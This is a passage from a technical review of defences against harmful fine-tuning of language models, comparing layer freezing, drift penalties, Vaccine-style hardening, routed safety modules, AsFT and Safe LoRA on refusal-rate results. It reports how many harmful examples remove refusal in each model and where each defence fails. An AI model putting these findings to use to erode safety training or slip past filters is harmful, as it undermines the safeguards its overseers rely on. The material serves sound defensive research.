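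In Yi-1.5-9B, both freezes worked almost equally well. Each left only eight of the 48 layers trainable, which may be too few for ten examples to do much damage, wherever those layers are. OLMo-2-13B is missing from the table because five or ten harmful examples didn't remove its refusal in these runs, even with nothing frozen.

The protection in Llama-3.1 held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusal at 25 and lost it at 100. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of harmful examples that is safe for one model is safe for another.

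A dataset is also unlikely to contain only harmful examples by accident, so Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on sets of 100 examples that mixed harmful examples with ordinary instructions. The table reports coherent refusals.

| Harmful examples in 100 | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

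With five harmful examples in the training data, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen kept most of its refusal and still learned the ordinary task. The researchers measured learning by the negative log-likelihood of reference answers absent from the training data, which is lower when the model assigns those answers higher probability. This measure fell from 1.942 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the layers frozen, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 with nothing frozen, so the frozen model made almost nine-tenths of the usual improvement. It also refused none of the harmless test requests.

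The matched freeze reached 1.35 to 1.37, better than either. It left layers 0 to 13 trainable, so the lower layers of Llama-3.1 may be a good place to learn this task, in which case a defence that freezes them would reduce task performance somewhat.

Freezing the band therefore helps an honest customer with a few bad examples in her data, but does little against someone who can choose how many to include. If a customer uploads 100 harmful examples and Llama-3.1 can tolerate ten, the provider's filter must catch at least 90, a far higher share than OpenAI's moderation tool caught in 2023. Current filters may be much better, but the customer can respond by uploading more harmful examples.

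### Leaving only one or two layers trainable

Lee and colleagues also tested freezing almost the whole network, leaving only the last one or two layers trainable. They again fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, and refusal rates still fell to between 0% and 13% in Llama-3.1, Tulu-3, Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5.

The two OLMo-2 models retained refusal much better. OLMo-2-7B refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests with two trainable layers and 66% to 73% with one. OLMo-2-13B refused 71% to 78% with two and 90% to 96% with one. Llama Guard rated at most 1% of the larger model's replies unsafe in either case.

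Having fewer trainable weights can't fully explain this. When the first two layers were trainable instead of the last two, OLMo-2-13B's refusal rate was only 1% to 3%. The advantage was less clear with one trainable layer, where the matched freeze gave refusal rates from 58% to 96%.

It isn't known why OLMo-2 differs from the other families. The practical value is also uncertain, because these runs used only harmful training data and so didn't test how well a model would learn a customer's task in one or two layers. Freezing 38 of 40 layers might keep a provider's service safe but make it too limited for most customers.

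### Where the damage goes

To find out how training had bypassed the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues remeasured the transition depth in the models they had trained with the freeze. It was above the frozen layers in every model.

| Model | Last frozen layer | Transition with nothing frozen | Transition with the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 15 | 15 | 17 |
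| OLMo-2-7B | 16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 39 | 36–40 | 43 |

Some of this shift is inevitable. The frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models, so copying the state of one into the other at those layers changes nothing. If the damaged model has lost its refusal, the transition must be above the last frozen layer. A two-layer shift, as in Tulu-3, is therefore weak evidence that the damage has moved to different layers.

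Llama-3.1 provides better evidence, because the transition moved much further than it had to. With the band frozen, copying the original state at layers 18, 21 or 24 restored almost no refusal, so the changes in the layers above were enough to prevent refusal even with the right input. With nothing frozen, the upper layers had changed too, but copying the original state at layer 15 could still restore refusal.

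The move also depended on which layers were frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left Llama's transition at layer 15 in all three runs, and freezing layers 0 to 11 put it at 15 or 18. The transition moved far only when the frozen layers included its original position. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about layer 29 or 30.

Lee and colleagues also tested the reverse by copying states from the damaged Llama into the original model. Copying at layer 28 cut the original model's refusal rate from 93–95% to zero. At the same layer, states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left 78% to 85% of refusals in place, so the loss wasn't simply a reaction to unfamiliar states. Copying at layer 12, inside the frozen part, had no effect.

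As the researchers froze more of Llama, the total weight change fell to as little as 55% of its usual size, but the average change to each unfrozen matrix rose to as much as 1.57 times its usual size. In the full fine-tuning runs, the model fitted the harmful examples about as well with layers 0 to 17 frozen (training loss of 0.14 to 0.16) as with nothing frozen (0.13 to 0.17). The remaining 14 layers had enough capacity to learn what the whole network would otherwise have learned.

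The main problem with turning a location into a defence is that copying states only shows where one particular damaged model can recover. Even if that result is accurate, training may be able to do the same damage through other layers once the band is frozen, even if it didn't need to use them before.

Hase and colleagues had already reported a similar gap for factual knowledge in 2023. They found that the layer where a tracing method locates a fact is not the layer where editing that fact works best. Freezing layers protects refusal only if training the other layers can't remove it, and the only way to find out is to freeze the chosen layers and train the rest on harmful data.

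The evidence for relocation is still narrow. Lee and colleagues tested a full series of boundaries in Llama-3.1 but only one boundary in each of the other models. They took harmful examples from one source and used at most 100 in any run.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Freezing up to the transition depth gave no benefit at a hundred harmful examples when measured by the number of coherent refusals. It looked more effective when measured by Llama Guard's ratings. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

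| Model | Nothing frozen | Frozen to transition depth | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The two measures differ because many replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Lee and colleagues pooled 1,800 replies from the frozen models and found that 30% matched no pattern of refusal but counted as safe, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Nearly all of these replies were fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and two-thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, one frozen Llama repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". This reply doesn't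 help anyone steal the data, but it contains none of the phrases that count as a refusal.

Freezing the band prevented some harm, and the matched freeze prevented much less in most models. The benefit was small in Llama-3.1, where about nine in ten replies were still unsafe, and large in OLMo-2-13B. The refusal count understates this benefit for someone who mainly wants to keep dangerous instructions out of users' hands. But about half or more of the replies were still unsafe in five of the six models.

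The gap between the measures was widest in Qwen2.5 with only its last one or two layers trainable. It explicitly refused only 6% to 13% of harmful requests, but Llama Guard rated at most 3% of its replies unsafe. Whether the defence appears to have worked therefore depends on which measure is reported.

### Why the two studies reach different results

Lee and colleagues write that the original evaluation of SPPFT used backdoor or ordinary data. They overlook its tests on mixed data and reverse DPO, so the two studies overlap more than their description suggests. The studies match most closely in their experiments on Llama-2 and Phi-3 with 100 harmful examples. Both groups used full fine-tuning, froze the same bands, made three passes over the data in batches of four, and took their test requests from AdvBench.

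Their results nevertheless differed widely. Li and colleagues found that the frozen models answered 25.6% and 23.3% of the harmful requests, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the models refused at most 10% and 5%.

The choice of measure explains only a little of this. A reply that repeats the request and adds a warning isn't a coherent refusal, but it might not count towards the harmful rate either. Llama Guard, which counts such replies as safe, still rated 81% to 90% of Llama-2's replies and 78% to 97% of Phi-3's as unsafe in the newer test.

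The data mix probably matters more. Li and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 normal ones, whereas Lee and colleagues used only harmful examples. The studies look more alike when compared by the fraction of harmful data instead of the number of harmful examples. In both, freezing worked well when about 5% of the data was harmful and largely failed at 15% to 17% (200 harmful examples out of 1,200 is 17%). This is an inference across different models, and the fraction can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1 kept its refusal after five harmful examples with no normal data, and SPPFT did much worse at 5% in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*.

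The learning rate may also contribute. It was 0.00001 in the mixed-data tests and 0.00002 when Lee and colleagues tested the same bands. But the mixed-data runs were also much longer, at about 825 training steps instead of 75, and the studies used different harmful examples, so the effect of the learning rate is hard to isolate.

Gentler training in the older study could still explain why SPPFT worked there, even though unprotected Phi-3 seemed about equally damaged in both studies. With nothing frozen, it answered 90.7% of harmful requests in the older study, and Llama Guard rated 86% to 96% of its replies unsafe in the newer one. Similar rates don't mean the training was equally strong, because once a model has lost nearly all its refusal, further training can barely raise them. In Llama-3.1, five harmful examples and a hundred both removed nearly all refusal when nothing was frozen, yet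 freezing worked with five and failed with a hundred.

Nobody has tested this directly. The obvious experiment is to train Phi-3 on 100 harmful examples, with and without the 1,000 normal ones, at both learning rates, and compare freezing the published band with a matched freeze over several runs.

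## Limiting or retraining selected layers instead of freezing them

Frozen layers can't learn from the new data, and the other layers can still learn to answer harmful requests. Some methods therefore limit how much the selected layers change instead of freezing them. Others retrain those layers before fine-tuning to strengthen refusal.

### How a penalty trades drift against learning

Training can limit a change by making it costly. The loss then has one term for the task and one for the drift of the chosen layers:

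$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l\in M}\|\Delta_l\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of protected layers, $\Delta_l$ is the change in layer $l$ (in its weights or in the vectors it produces), and $\lambda$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

Suppose that moving a single weight by $x$ gives a task loss of $(x-10)^2$, which is lowest at $x=10$. With a penalty of $\lambda x^2$ added, the total is lowest at $x=10/(1+\lambda)$.

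| $\lambda$ | Movement | Task loss | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 96% |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 81 | 19% |
| Frozen | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Halving the weight's movement loses only a quarter of the improvement, because the gains shrink as the weight approaches its best value. In a real model, other weights can partly compensate for the restrained one. This reduces the loss in task performance, but the changes to those other weights may also weaken refusal.

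A layer's drift is only a proxy for damage to refusal, because a layer can change a lot without affecting refusal or change slightly in a direction that weakens it. Kim and colleagues state the aim directly, which is to lower the task loss while letting the loss on refusals rise by no more than a small tolerance.

In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues therefore penalise only the parts of an update that they estimate will reduce safety. They select these parts by direction rather than by layer. A part with value $c$ stays the same if $c$ is positive (good for safety) and shrinks to $c/(1+\lambda w^2)$ if $c$ is negative, where $w$ is the part's importance. With $\lambda=12$ and $w=0.5$, a value of −8 shrinks to −2, while a value of 8 doesn't change.

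### Finding layers that change more on harmful prompts

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, select both. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked problems in maths, code and general reasoning. The data contained no harmful content, but the share of harmful responses to 300 test requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

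They choose the layers as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model once without protection.
2. Run 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model, and record each layer's vector at the last position.
3. Measure how much each layer has changed on the harmful prompts, and separately on the harmless ones.
4. Divide the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones, and look for a run of layers where the ratio peaks.

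The measure of change comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold a layer's vectors in the original model, one row per prompt, and $Y$ those in the fine-tuned model, both with the average subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},\qquad r=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

CKA is 1 if the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated or grown. In layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones, so the ratio of 1 − CKA on harmful prompts to 1 − CKA on harmless ones is 0.181/0.080, or about 2.3.

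The peaks covered layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model. Both ranges lie between 54% and 72% of the way through the network, much deeper than the bands that scaling found in the Llama models and close to the 65% depth at which copying states reversed the damage in Qwen2.5-14B. That makes sense because the results of CKA and copying states both depend on what fine-tuning changed, whereas scaling uses only the original model.

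Choosing the peak takes some judgement. In the 7B model, layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 all had higher ratios than layer 19, which was selected. Zhu and colleagues discount the early layers because their vectors barely changed on either kind of prompt, which makes the ratio unreliable.

### A model that recognises harm but doesn't act on it

Zhu and colleagues also trained two linear probes on every layer, before and after fine-tuning. The first separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an accuracy of about 0.98 in both models, before and after fine-tuning. The second, applied only to harmful requests, predicted whether the model would refuse or answer. After fine-tuning, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

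The probe's accuracy fell from over 90% to chance. The paper's introduction describes this as a fall in refusal itself, but its results contradict that, since the fine-tuned 3B model still answered only about one in five harmful requests.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the decision to refuse and left the recognition of harm intact. Lee and colleagues' probe results suggest the same for models trained on harmful data. But the 0.98 is limited evidence that recognition survived, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and their vocabulary alone may separate them. The decision probe had few answered requests to train on, since the original 3B model answered only about 26 of the 300. The probe first beat guessing at layer 18, with an accuracy of 0.923 against 0.917.

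The probe may also read the vector too early, before the reply begins, because the model's answer may often be determined later, during its written reasoning. After fine-tuning, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning for 46% of the harmful requests. Of those replies, 42% were harmful, compared with 2% of replies without written reasoning.

### Penalising movement away from refusal

The penalty needs a direction that stands for refusal. Zhu and colleagues pair each of 520 harmful requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant answer. At each layer, they subtract the average vector at the end of the compliant answers from the average at the end of the refusals, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the safety direction $\hat S_l$. The penalty applies to movement along it:

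$$d_l=(h_l^{\text{tuned}}-h_l^{\text{original}})\cdot\hat S_l,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}d_l^2$$

If three layers move by −4, 0 and 2 along $\hat S_l$, the average squared movement is 20/3, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the penalty is about 3.3. Halving every movement cuts the penalty to about 0.8. Movement at right angles to $\hat S_l$ adds no penalty, so the layers can still learn in thousands of other directions.

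Penalising changes to the outputs of selected layers restrains more of the model than freezing those layers, because it also limits changes in the layers below them. The layers above the selected set remain free to change.

Training applies the penalty only to the maths and code examples. Zhu and colleagues argue that the restraint carries over to harmful requests because LoRA adds the same weights whatever the input. Adding the same weights doesn't guarantee this, because their effect depends on the vector they multiply. The restraint did carry over in practice, and in the selected layers of the 7B model, the average movement on harmful prompts shrank from −7.08 to 0.05.

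### Results on the 3B and 7B models

The table gives the harmful rate, which here is the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini rated at least 3 out of 5 for harm. It also gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful rate | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| 3B | None | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
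| 3B | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B | Before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| 7B | None | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| 7B | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

Applying the penalty to the first choice of layers was enough in the 7B model but barely helped in the 3B model. In the 3B model, movement in layers 20 to 26 fell almost to zero, but movement in the layers above them stayed as large as before. When the penalty covered only layers 20 and 21, the average movement in layers 22 to 26 grew to 2.8 times its usual size. Freezing layers has the same problem, because training can still change the unfrozen ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore widened the set to layers 19 to 32, and the harmful rate returned to its original level.

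Widening the set of restrained layers in the 7B model made the results worse. Zhu and colleagues point out that layers 21 to 23 had changed more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. They suggest that restraining these layers blocks ordinary learning and pushes the change into higher layers.

Chance could explain some of these differences, because each row comes from a single training run. Zhu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight on layers 19 to 32 of the 3B model. The harmful rate was 7.7% at a weight of 0.01, 10.3% at 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5, 9.3% at 1 and 13.3% at 5. Doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 raised the rate by about eight points, so a gap of that size between two sets of layers is weak evidence that one set is better. Inconsistent scoring by the judge doesn't explain the variation, since scoring the same replies again changed the rate by at most 1.3 points.

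The 3B model's recovery also looks less complete when the replies are examined. With layers 19 to 32 penalised, 181 of the 300 replies fell into repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. The judge was given only the text after the reasoning and counted all 181 as refusals. Only 89 replies refused briefly or after normal reasoning, compared with 149 when the penalty covered layers 20 to 26. If loops with harmful content are counted as harmful answers, the total is 86 for the wider penalty and 79 for the narrower one, so by this count widening the penalty didn't help.

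With the penalty, the 7B model wrote out its reasoning in 18% of its replies to harmful requests, down from 60%. When it did, it gave a harmful answer about as often as before. Much of the recovery therefore came from the model using this newly learned style less often.

It is hard to tell how much task learning the penalty prevents, because ordinary fine-tuning did little to improve these models' test scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model scored 33.3% originally, 35.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.3% with the penalty. The 3B model's scores were 29.7%, 28.6% and 25.9%, in the same order.

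The evidence is also limited to these two models, because Zhu and colleagues tested the penalty only where safety fell while reasoning held up. The same kind of training didn't raise the harmful rate of Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B. SafetyBench accuracy did fall, from 71% to 63% in Gemma and from 68% to 36% in Ministral, but both models also got worse at competition maths.

### Hardening layers during alignment

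A provider can also prepare a model before any customer fine-tunes it. An earlier method called Vaccine does this while it trains a base model to refuse. At each step, it works out which small change to every layer's output would do most to make refusals less likely. It adds that change and trains the model to refuse anyway. With $g_l$ for the gradient of the refusal loss at layer $l$'s output, and $g$ for the gradients of all layers together, the change is

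$$\varepsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g\|}$$

where $\rho$ sets its size. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, apply the change to only eight layers at each step and freeze the others for that step. Their method, T-Vaccine, draws the eight at random, and favours layers where harmful examples produce large gradients. If three layers have gradients of size 6, 3 and 1, their chances in a single draw are 60%, 30% and 10%.

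Liu and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B in this way and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a mix of film reviews and harmful data. The table shows what share of replies to harmful requests a moderation model rated unsafe.

| Harmful share of data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine (all layers) | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
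| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

T-Vaccine beat Vaccine in every row, but nearly half the replies were still unsafe when 40% of the data was harmful. T-Vaccine's average accuracy on the film reviews was 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for Vaccine and 94.4% for ordinary alignment. At 10% harmful data, 25.6% of Gemma-2-2B's replies were unsafe with T-Vaccine, compared with 34.1% with Vaccine. In Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B, Vaccine had already brought the unsafe share below 5%, which left little room for improvement.

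This comparison doesn't isolate the choice of layers, because T-Vaccine also freezes most of the network at each step. Liu and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, where they applied the original Vaccine to only the first layers of Llama-2 and varied how many. With about 20 layers, 14.6% of replies were unsafe, against 23.8% with all 32. Perturbing the last layers therefore seems to make unsafe replies more common, although the researchers didn't try 20 layers from elsewhere in the network.

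Another T-Vaccine result makes the choice of layers look less important. The method did about as well when it drew 17 layers at each step (14.2% unsafe) as when it drew eight (15.0%). Drawing 17 of 32 layers must include many low-ranked ones, yet the unsafe rate did not rise. Some of the benefit may come from training a different subset at each step, whichever layers it contains.

### Adding safety modules to selected layers

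*UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds new modules to selected layers of an aligned model. To choose the layers, it trains a linear probe on each one to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and picks those whose probes have the lowest average loss on unseen prompts. The loss is lower when the probe gives the correct label a higher probability (0.11 at 90%, 0.51 at 60%).

In each of these layers, Sun and colleagues copy the feed-forward part several times and add a router, a small component that decides how much each copy contributes. Training has two stages:

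1. Train the copies and the router on 1,000 harmful requests, with the original feed-forward part frozen and switched off.
2. Freeze all the feed-forward parts and train only the router, on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones, to send harmful requests to the copies and harmless ones to the original.

A provider can make the model more or less cautious without retraining it by adjusting a setting between 0 and 1, which shifts the router towards the original or the copies. The next table uses the middle setting. Safety is measured leniently, as the share of replies that did not receive the worst harm rating, averaged over four tests. A lower XSTest score means more over-refusal.

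| Model | Safety before | Ordinary safety training | UpSafe°C | XSTest before and after UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 87.6% | 91.6% | 96.4 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.8% | 84.3% | 92.6% | 93.6 → 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 84.9% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.8 → 90.8 |

Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, stayed at 71.2%, whereas ordinary safety training lowered it to 63.8%. However, the Qwen models refused more harmless requests.

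These figures describe the models after safety training but before any customer fine-tuning. Ranking layers by how easily harm can be read from them makes sense for a router, which relies on that signal. But refusal isn't necessarily most fragile in those layers, because harm remained as readable as before in the Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues damaged. Later fine-tuning could also cause routing errors by shifting the signal the router reads, as happened with Lee and colleagues' probes.

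### Comparison with a limit on the whole model

If choosing layers matters, a limit on selected layers should do better than the same limit everywhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, apply a limit without selecting layers. They subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment direction, and penalise the part of each update that is at right angles to it:

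$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|C_\perp\Delta W\|^2$$

Here $C_\perp$ removes the part of the update $\Delta W$ that lies along the alignment direction. If that direction were the first axis of a plane, the penalty at $\lambda=1$ would be 16 for an update of (3, 4) and 0 for an update of (3, 0).

With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest news articles to sort by topic, AsFT protected four models well:

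| Model | Unsafe replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary → AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% → 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% → 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% → 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% → 86.6% |

Weights between 0.1 and 10 worked about equally well, and accuracy dropped above 10, as the one-weight example would suggest.

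The alignment direction may matter less than Yang and colleagues believe. They found that updates from harmful fine-tuning had an average cosine of only 0.0006 with it, so almost all of the update is perpendicular to that direction. The same is probably true of updates from harmless tasks, since almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. AsFT may therefore work mainly by keeping the whole update small. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only the part along the alignment direction and found no benefit, but that part would have been close to zero already. Penalising the total size of the update would test this explanation.

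AsFT shows that a penalty can protect refusal well without selecting layers, but it doesn't show that selection is useless. A direct test would apply the same penalty to all layers, to a selected set, and to random sets of the same size, with several runs of each, but none of these papers includes that test in its main results. Zhu and colleagues tried sets of different sizes, but not all layers or random sets. Yang and colleagues didn't try a subset. Liu and colleagues compared some layers with all of them, but not with a random choice. For now, the best-supported advantage of working on fewer layers is lower memory use. T-Vaccine needed 32% less memory than Vaccine on Llama-2-7B, which let the alignment run on a consumer graphics card.

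## Restoring selected layers after fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune a model without restrictions and repair it afterwards. The simplest repair is to put back all the original weights, which restores refusal completely but erases everything the model learned in fine-tuning. Several methods therefore try to undo only the part of the update that weakened refusal.

Most of these methods score each layer separately and repair the ones with the worst scores. The repaired layers can be anywhere in the network, whereas SPPFT freezes a band of adjacent layers.

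### How Safe LoRA chooses and repairs a layer

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between the aligned model and its base model. For each weight matrix they compute

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

$V$ contains everything that alignment training changed, including both instruction following and refusal. Hsu and colleagues assume that fine-tuning updates are safe if their directions are similar to those in $V$, and that updates in other directions weaken refusal.

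The method builds a matrix $C$ from $V$ and multiplies the fine-tuning update $D$ by it. The product $CD$ keeps mainly the part of $D$ that lies along the directions in $V$. The method then computes the cosine between $D$ and $CD$, treating each matrix as one long vector. If the cosine is below a threshold $\tau$, $CD$ replaces $D$. Otherwise, $D$ stays as it is.

In a 2×2 example where alignment training changed only the first entry, $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and therefore $C=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$. If fine-tuning adds $D=\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0.8)$, then $CD=\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0)$, and the cosine between $D$ and $CD$ is $0.36/(1\times0.6)=0.6$. Safe LoRA would keep $D$ at a threshold of 0.5 but replace it with $CD$ at a threshold of 0.7, reducing the size of the update from 1 to 0.6.

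The method needs the base model but no training data or further training. Hsu and colleagues found that a copy of the aligned model with its refusal removed can replace the base model with almost the same results.

The Safe LoRA paper uses "layer" to mean a single weight matrix. It attaches LoRA to two attention matrices in each of Llama-2's 32 transformer layers, for a total of 64. The seven layers it reports repairing, about 11%, are seven of these 64 matrices.

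### Two versions of the projection

The paper gives two formulas for the projection, an exact one and a faster one that the main experiments use:

$$\hat C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|}$$

Computing the exact version took 2.17 seconds on one graphics card, and the faster one took 0.0086 seconds. The two can behave very differently, although Hsu and colleagues call the faster version an approximation. The exact version keeps everything that lies along any direction in $V$, however little alignment training changed the weights in that direction. If $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$, its directions cover the whole space, so $\hat C$ leaves every update unchanged. The faster version gives $C\approx\mathrm{diag}(0.995,0.01)$, which keeps almost all of the first entry of $D$ but only about 1% of the second.

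The same applies to any square $V$ of full rank, meaning one whose directions cover the whole space. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues repaired in Llama-2 are square, yet the exact version restored safety. After training on 100 harmful examples, the average harm rating was 4.66 out of 5 without repair, 1.18 with the exact version and 1.055 with the faster one. Either $V$ had less than full rank for these matrices, or rounding errors made the computed inverse inexact.

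The faster version also divides by the size of $V$ rather than its square, so the strength of the repair depends on how far alignment training moved the weights. If $V$ were $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ in the earlier example, $C$ would also be $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, and $CD$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(1.2,0)$. The repair would then increase the size of the update from 1 to 1.2. The cosine would still be 0.6, because it does not depend on length. Since Safe LoRA uses the cosine to choose which matrices to repair, the scale of $C$ affects only the strength of the repair.

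### What Safe LoRA restored

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models to summarise conversations, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. They then calculated the share of harmful requests whose replies contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They scored the summaries with Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Not refused, original | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | Rouge-1, original | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
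|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 34.0 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | 28.7 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | 32.4 | 50.0 | 46.5 |

Safe LoRA reversed 86% of the damage in Llama-2, 72% in Llama-3 and 67% in Gemma. It kept 95% of the improvement in summaries for Llama-2 and 98% for Llama-3, but only 80% for Gemma.

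Adding ten examples of safe answers to the training data is much simpler than Safe LoRA and worked about as well on the Llama models. When Hsu and colleagues tried it, Llama-2 failed to refuse 10.3% of harmful requests and Llama-3 8.5%. But it hardly helped Gemma, which failed to refuse 90.6%. It also did little when Llama-2 was trained on about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples, presumably because ten examples are a tiny part of such a large dataset. In that test, Llama-2 failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA, 80.0% with the safe examples and 6.7% with Safe LoRA.

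To test Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on only 100 harmful examples, then projected all 64 matrices. Afterward, the model failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests, the same rate as before fine-tuning, and scored 6.34 on a ten-point test of conversation quality, compared with 6.31 for the original. This result is less informative than it looks, because the projection may have removed nearly the whole update, and an update trained only on harmful examples contains nothing worth keeping.

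### How many matrices to repair

A threshold of 0.35 selected seven matrices in Llama-2. For Llama-3, Hsu and colleagues projected about 35% of the matrices, and they attribute the difference to Llama-3's weaker alignment. They also repaired more matrices when the data contained more harmful examples:

| Harmful share of data | Matrices repaired | Not refused, ordinary LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA |
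|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 18 | 66.7% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 34 | 80.9% | 10.3% |

Refusal remained strong in these runs, and the summaries stayed about as good. But a provider wouldn't normally know what share of the training data is harmful, so it would need another way to choose the number of matrices. One possible guide is a score that Hsu and colleagues compute from the distance between each update and its projection. In Llama-2, the score was 0.80 after training on harmless Alpaca data, 0.73 after training on the mixed data and 0.45 after training on harmful examples alone. A large harmless update would also lower the score, because the score depends on distance, so it may not work as well when customers choose their own training settings.

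The results also vary between runs. With ordinary LoRA and about 10% harmful data, Llama-2 failed to refuse 18.2% of requests in this experiment and 45.5% in the main one, although the set-up appears to be the same. This 27-point difference is far larger than Safe LoRA's six-point gain in the first row of the table.

Hsu and colleagues varied the number of matrices they repaired in Llama-2 and found that repairing more tended to reduce the quality of the summaries. They always chose the matrices with the lowest cosines and didn't compare them with a random selection of the same size, so it is unclear how much the selection rule adds to the effect of projecting a few matrices.

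### Does repairing layers separately break their continuity?

Yang and colleagues, who developed AsFT, object that Safe LoRA treats each layer on its own. During fine-tuning, layer 10, for example, adapts to layer 9's output. If a repair then changes layer 9 but not layer 10, layer 10 receives input it wasn't trained on. Freezing avoids this problem because the other layers are trained with the frozen ones in place.

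To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, mixing different proportions of harmful data into the training data. AsFT uses the same $V$ as Safe LoRA, but applies it through a penalty during training.

| Harmful share | Unsafe replies, ordinary | Safe LoRA | AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
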